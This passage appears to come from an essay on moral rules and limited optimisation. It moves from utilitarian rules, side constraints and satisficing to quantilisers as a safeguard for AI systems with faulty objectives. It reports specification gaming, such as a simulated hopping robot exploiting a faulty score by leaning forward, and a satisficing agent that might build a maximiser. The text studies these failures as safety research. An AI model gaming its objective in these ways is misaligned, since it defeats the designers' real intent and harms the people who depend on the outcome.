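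A utilitarian can also support strict punishment for acts that might, very rarely, be right. Suppose an official believes that torturing a prisoner is the only way to find a nuclear bomb. If millions of lives are really at stake, he should be willing to go to prison for it, so the law can punish every torturer. This deters officials who are insincere or only half convinced, but it does little to stop one who is completely convinced and mistaken.

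### Distrusting arguments for harm

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argues that people's mistakes about power tend to favour themselves. He thinks people evolved to believe sincerely that they are seeking power for the good of the group, and then to use it for their own benefit. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". Someone's belief that everyone would benefit if she seized power is therefore weak evidence that they would.

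Suppose that cheating would really benefit the country in one of 100 elections, and that candidates believe it would in 30 of them, including that one. Candidates who hold this belief are then right only one time in 30. Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe "even when it would provide a net benefit". He avoids saying "even when it *seems* to", because people would reply that in their own case cheating really would help.

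Philosophers often test such rules with cases in which killing one person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky considers replying that a human being can't be certain of that, but he calls this a dodge, since life can force such choices on people. He accepts that killing the one would be right for minds without the bias. He adds that minds that overestimated the harm they did to others would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. He therefore sees the ban as a way for consequentialists to correct for a known human bias.

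The essay offers little evidence for its account of evolution, but the rule doesn't depend on that account. A poor historical record of people who seized power for the common good would be enough to support the rule. The argument is weaker against harmful plans that bring the planner no power or advantage, because the bias it describes is towards self-interest.

### Rules chosen by a wrong objective

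A utilitarian picks rules by the same objective she would otherwise use to pick acts. Consider the agent that counts only x and starts with 10 units of x and 90 of y. Suppose someone proposes a rule against converting more than half of the y into x. The agent would then stop at x = 55, where true value is 14.12, almost the best possible. But it judges rules by how much x they produce, and this one produces 55 when it could have 100. It will adopt the rule only if breaking it would lose the agent more than 45 units of x in some other way, for example because people who value y would resist.

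The same agent would adopt rules against careless arithmetic and overconfidence, because those rules help it get more x. Two-level theories therefore protect people from bad calculation and bias much better than from a wrong objective. For example, a utilitarian who thinks pigs don't matter may choose excellent rules about honesty between butchers and customers but no rules about how to treat pigs.

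Inherited rules offer more protection than rules an agent works out for itself. People with many different values shaped the customs that Mill relied on, so a custom may protect something that a utilitarian has left out of her objective. Someone who follows a custom of respecting privacy only because it seems to make people happy still protects privacy. But once she starts to reform her customs, she uses her objective to choose which ones to keep. Customs also have their society's blind spots, as in Rome, where they protected slave-owners.

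### Morality kept from the public

Henry Sidgwick concluded in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that if most people would misuse an exception to a moral rule, it may be right for an enlightened few to make the exception secretly, even though it would be wrong to do so openly. He added that utilitarians should keep this doctrine fairly secret too. Philosophers call this kind of morality esoteric.

Bernard Williams objected that such a morality can't work in the open. Blame, for example, influences people partly because they think they deserve it, so it would lose some of its force if they learned that their critics blamed them only for the useful effects. A utilitarian government ruling people who weren't utilitarians would have to manipulate them, and would probably need coercion or severe political restrictions to survive. Williams compared utilitarians who leave the local morality in place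 for its good effects to colonial administrators, which is close to the position Mill held in the East India Company.

Secrecy also makes a wrong objective harder to correct, because people who don't know what their rulers are trying to maximise can't point out what is missing from it.

Williams had another reason to doubt that utilitarians should act on their theory. A utilitarian must do whatever is just enough to prevent the worst outcome, including striking first. An enemy who knows this will prepare something worse, and the conflict escalates even though each step seems justified. To limit conflicts, people need to be reliably disposed to do less than the calculation requires, even when restraint leads to a worse outcome in a particular case.

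Williams admitted that this argument appeals to utility. He concluded that utilitarianism's fate is to "usher itself from the scene", and left open whether this makes the theory unacceptable or only means that nobody should accept it. If Parfit is right that a theory can be self-effacing without being false, the second reading is better.

In *Esoteric Altruism*, Sebo (2023) asks whether effective altruism can give the same answer. Effective altruism is a practical project for people to carry out, so it has failed if trying to do the most good reliably does less good.

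According to Sebo, effective altruism could have this problem in several ways. Its members might hardly ever use its central idea, just as an astronomy club that called itself the string theory club would hardly ever use string theory. They might have to keep the project secret because most people would carry it out badly. Or even the members might do harm whenever they tried to do the most good, and have to persuade themselves to stop trying. Sebo thinks effective altruism needs only a moderate amount of indirectness, discretion and self-deception, as many ordinary projects do. For example, people who saw their families mainly as a means to doing good would probably be bad parents or partners.

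Sebo also doubts the extreme version of the objection, because it implies that weighing costs and benefits is reliable only for showing that it is unreliable for everything else. This is less strange than it sounds, since a gambler can learn from his bank statements that he is bad at picking horses without being able to pick a winner. Sebo regards the question as empirical and still open, though he expects effective altruism to survive it.

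### Side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, which forbid certain ways of treating people whatever goal the agent has. A constraint against killing differs from a goal of minimising killings because it applies to the agent's own actions. If a mob will kill five people unless the authorities hang an innocent man, officials who want to minimise killings will hang him, but officials who accept the constraint will refuse. Nozick argued that each person is a separate individual with only one life, so nobody may sacrifice one person to benefit others.

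Suppose other people own the y in the two-good example, and a constraint forbids the agent from taking it without their consent. The constraint protects y even if the agent thinks it is worthless and nobody can say what it is worth. It also prevents the improvement from taking the first forty units, unless the owners agree.

A side constraint can be wrong, just as an objective can. When slavery was legal, someone who believed that nobody may ever take another person's legal property would have refused to help a slave escape. Nozick thought taxing people's earnings was on a par with forced labour. If he was mistaken, his constraints would wrongly stop a government from taxing the rich to feed the starving, much as British ministers' beliefs about who should pay led them to close the soup kitchens in Ireland.

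An absolute constraint also forbids killing one innocent person to save a billion. Nozick said he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether constraints may give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Many philosophers think constraints may give way when the stakes pass some threshold. But then somebody has to estimate whether they do, and a planner who thinks utopia is worth a trillion lives will usually conclude that they do. Even an absolute ban on killing requires estimates, because every car journey has some chance of killing a pedestrian and the ban must specify how much risk is allowed.

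### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for choosing a good enough option instead of looking for the best. He was describing how people with limited time and information make decisions. Michael Slote and some other consequentialists later made it a criterion of rightness, under which an act can be right if its results are good enough.

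Satisficing permits acts that are worse for no reason. Suppose one button saves 10 people, another equally easy to press saves 50, and the threshold is 10. Satisficing permits the agent to let the other 40 die, although nobody gains from their deaths. Ord's suggestion of doing "most of the good" avoids this, because he still ranks saving 50 above saving 10. A satisficer could reply that an agent may do less than the best only when doing the best would require a sacrifice. That rules out saving only 10, but the permission then depends on the agent's sacrifice rather than on whether the result is good enough.

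Satisficing also fails to exclude terrible acts. An agent that counts only x and is satisfied with 80 units may stop there, with a true value of 13.42, or it may convert everything to x, since 100 units are also enough, and end with a true value of 10. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a satisficing AI as one that takes the first action above its threshold. The hope is that ways to cheat the objective are harder to find than what the designers wanted. But if the first such action is harmful, the agent will take it.

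Errors in a utility function can still be less dangerous when people are easy to please. Cross and colleagues consider a world with a finite number of outcomes, scored from 0 to 1. Suppose there are a million outcomes and people regard 1,000 of them as perfect. An agent's utility function must then be wrong about at least 1,001 outcomes before unlimited optimisation is certain to lead to the worst one. If people regard no outcome as perfect, one error can be enough. This protection depends on what people really value, so an agent can't get it by lowering its own threshold.

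### Quantilisers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to pass a threshold. The announced paper, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, appeared in 2016 and proposes an agent called a quantiliser. A quantiliser starts with a list of actions, weighted for example by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, using the original weights. If the weights reflect human behaviour and people rarely build maximisers, the quantiliser will rarely build one.

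Suppose a person is equally likely to take any of a million actions, one of which causes a disaster. With q = 0.01, a quantiliser picks at random from the 10,000 actions its objective ranks highest. The chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if the objective mistakenly ranks the disastrous action among them, and zero otherwise. A maximiser would be certain to cause the disaster if its objective ranked that action first. More generally, a quantiliser takes no action more than 1/q times as often as people ordinarily do, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times theirs, however wrong its objective is.

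The table applies this to the three plans from the discussion of Goldilocks' law: a disaster worth −100, which the objective ranks first; a good plan worth 1; and a useless plan worth 0. Ordinary conduct here means the agent's starting behaviour in that discussion.

| q | Chance of disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary conduct) | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002% | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.99 |
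| 0.0001 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 100% | −100 |

A quantiliser uses only the ranking of plans, so it makes no difference how high the disastrous plan scores. If designers know that ordinary conduct brings disaster once in a million times, and they can accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, they can set q at 0.01 without knowing which plan is disastrous. Cross and colleagues see their results as a reason to build agents that limit optimisation in this way, rather than relying only on training an agent before releasing it.

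### What the bound assumes

The bound is relative to ordinary conduct, so it is reassuring only if ordinary conduct is safe. In Cross and colleagues' railway example, one of the four switch settings causes a crash, and the agent ranks it first. If the list gives the four settings equal weight, a quantiliser with q = 0.25 causes the crash every time. If the weights match the choices of trained signallers who cause a crash once in a million decisions, q = 0.01 limits the risk of a crash to 1 in 10,000. Ordinary conduct also includes wrongs that people don't recognise. If killing pigs is a moral catastrophe, a quantiliser modelled on people who eat pork will probably continue the killing.

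Ordinary conduct may also seem harmless only because its hidden benefits and harms cancel out. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden value of +1,000 and the other half −1,000, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions, and the average falls to −1,000. The average harm has only doubled, which the bound allows, but there are no longer any benefits to offset it.

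*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantiliser's guarantee on overall results requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its score. With that limit, a quantiliser offers the best guarantee of any strategy. If actions can be better or worse than their scores without limit, the only strategy with any guarantee is to copy ordinary conduct exactly.

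Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a faulty score. In one, a program controlled a one-legged hopping robot and earned points for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to move forward without falling. Programs that maximised the faulty scores did badly on the real tasks, and quantilisers beat them on all three. Compared with plain imitation of human players, quantilisers did clearly better only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that the quantilisers tested were only approximations of true ones, because they learned from a limited number of human games.

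The bound covers only a single choice. An agent that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk 10,000 times has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Combinations of actions can be worse. Suppose three actions are harmless separately but disastrous together. If people take each one independently once in a thousand choices, they combine all three once in a billion. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 might take each action once in ten choices, and so combine them once in a thousand. It could restore the bound by choosing a whole sequence of actions at once, but it would then improve much less on each choice.

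A quantiliser also needs accurate information about ordinary conduct. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a related method that penalises an AI system for departing from a trustworthy person's behaviour. They prove that the penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced system if departures are measured against a learned prediction of that behaviour, and they found some evidence of this problem when training a language model.

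A quantiliser that relied on a prediction could also fail, because a cautious predictor assigns some probability to actions it has never seen. If it gives a disastrous action a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the true figure is one in a billion, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may take that action once in a hundred choices.

Finally, making a system safer tends to make it less powerful. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, concludes that a quantiliser can probably be about as safe as a human if it isn't much more capable than one, and that the guarantee weakens as designers make it more powerful. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar trade-off when designers score an agent's actions directly, for instance by how well they imitate people's. Designers who score outcomes instead can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

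The limit applies to rare good actions as much as to disasters. If one Roman official in a million would have tried to abolish slavery, a quantiliser modelled on Roman officials with q = 0.01 would try at most once in 10,000 choices, even if its objective ranked abolition first.
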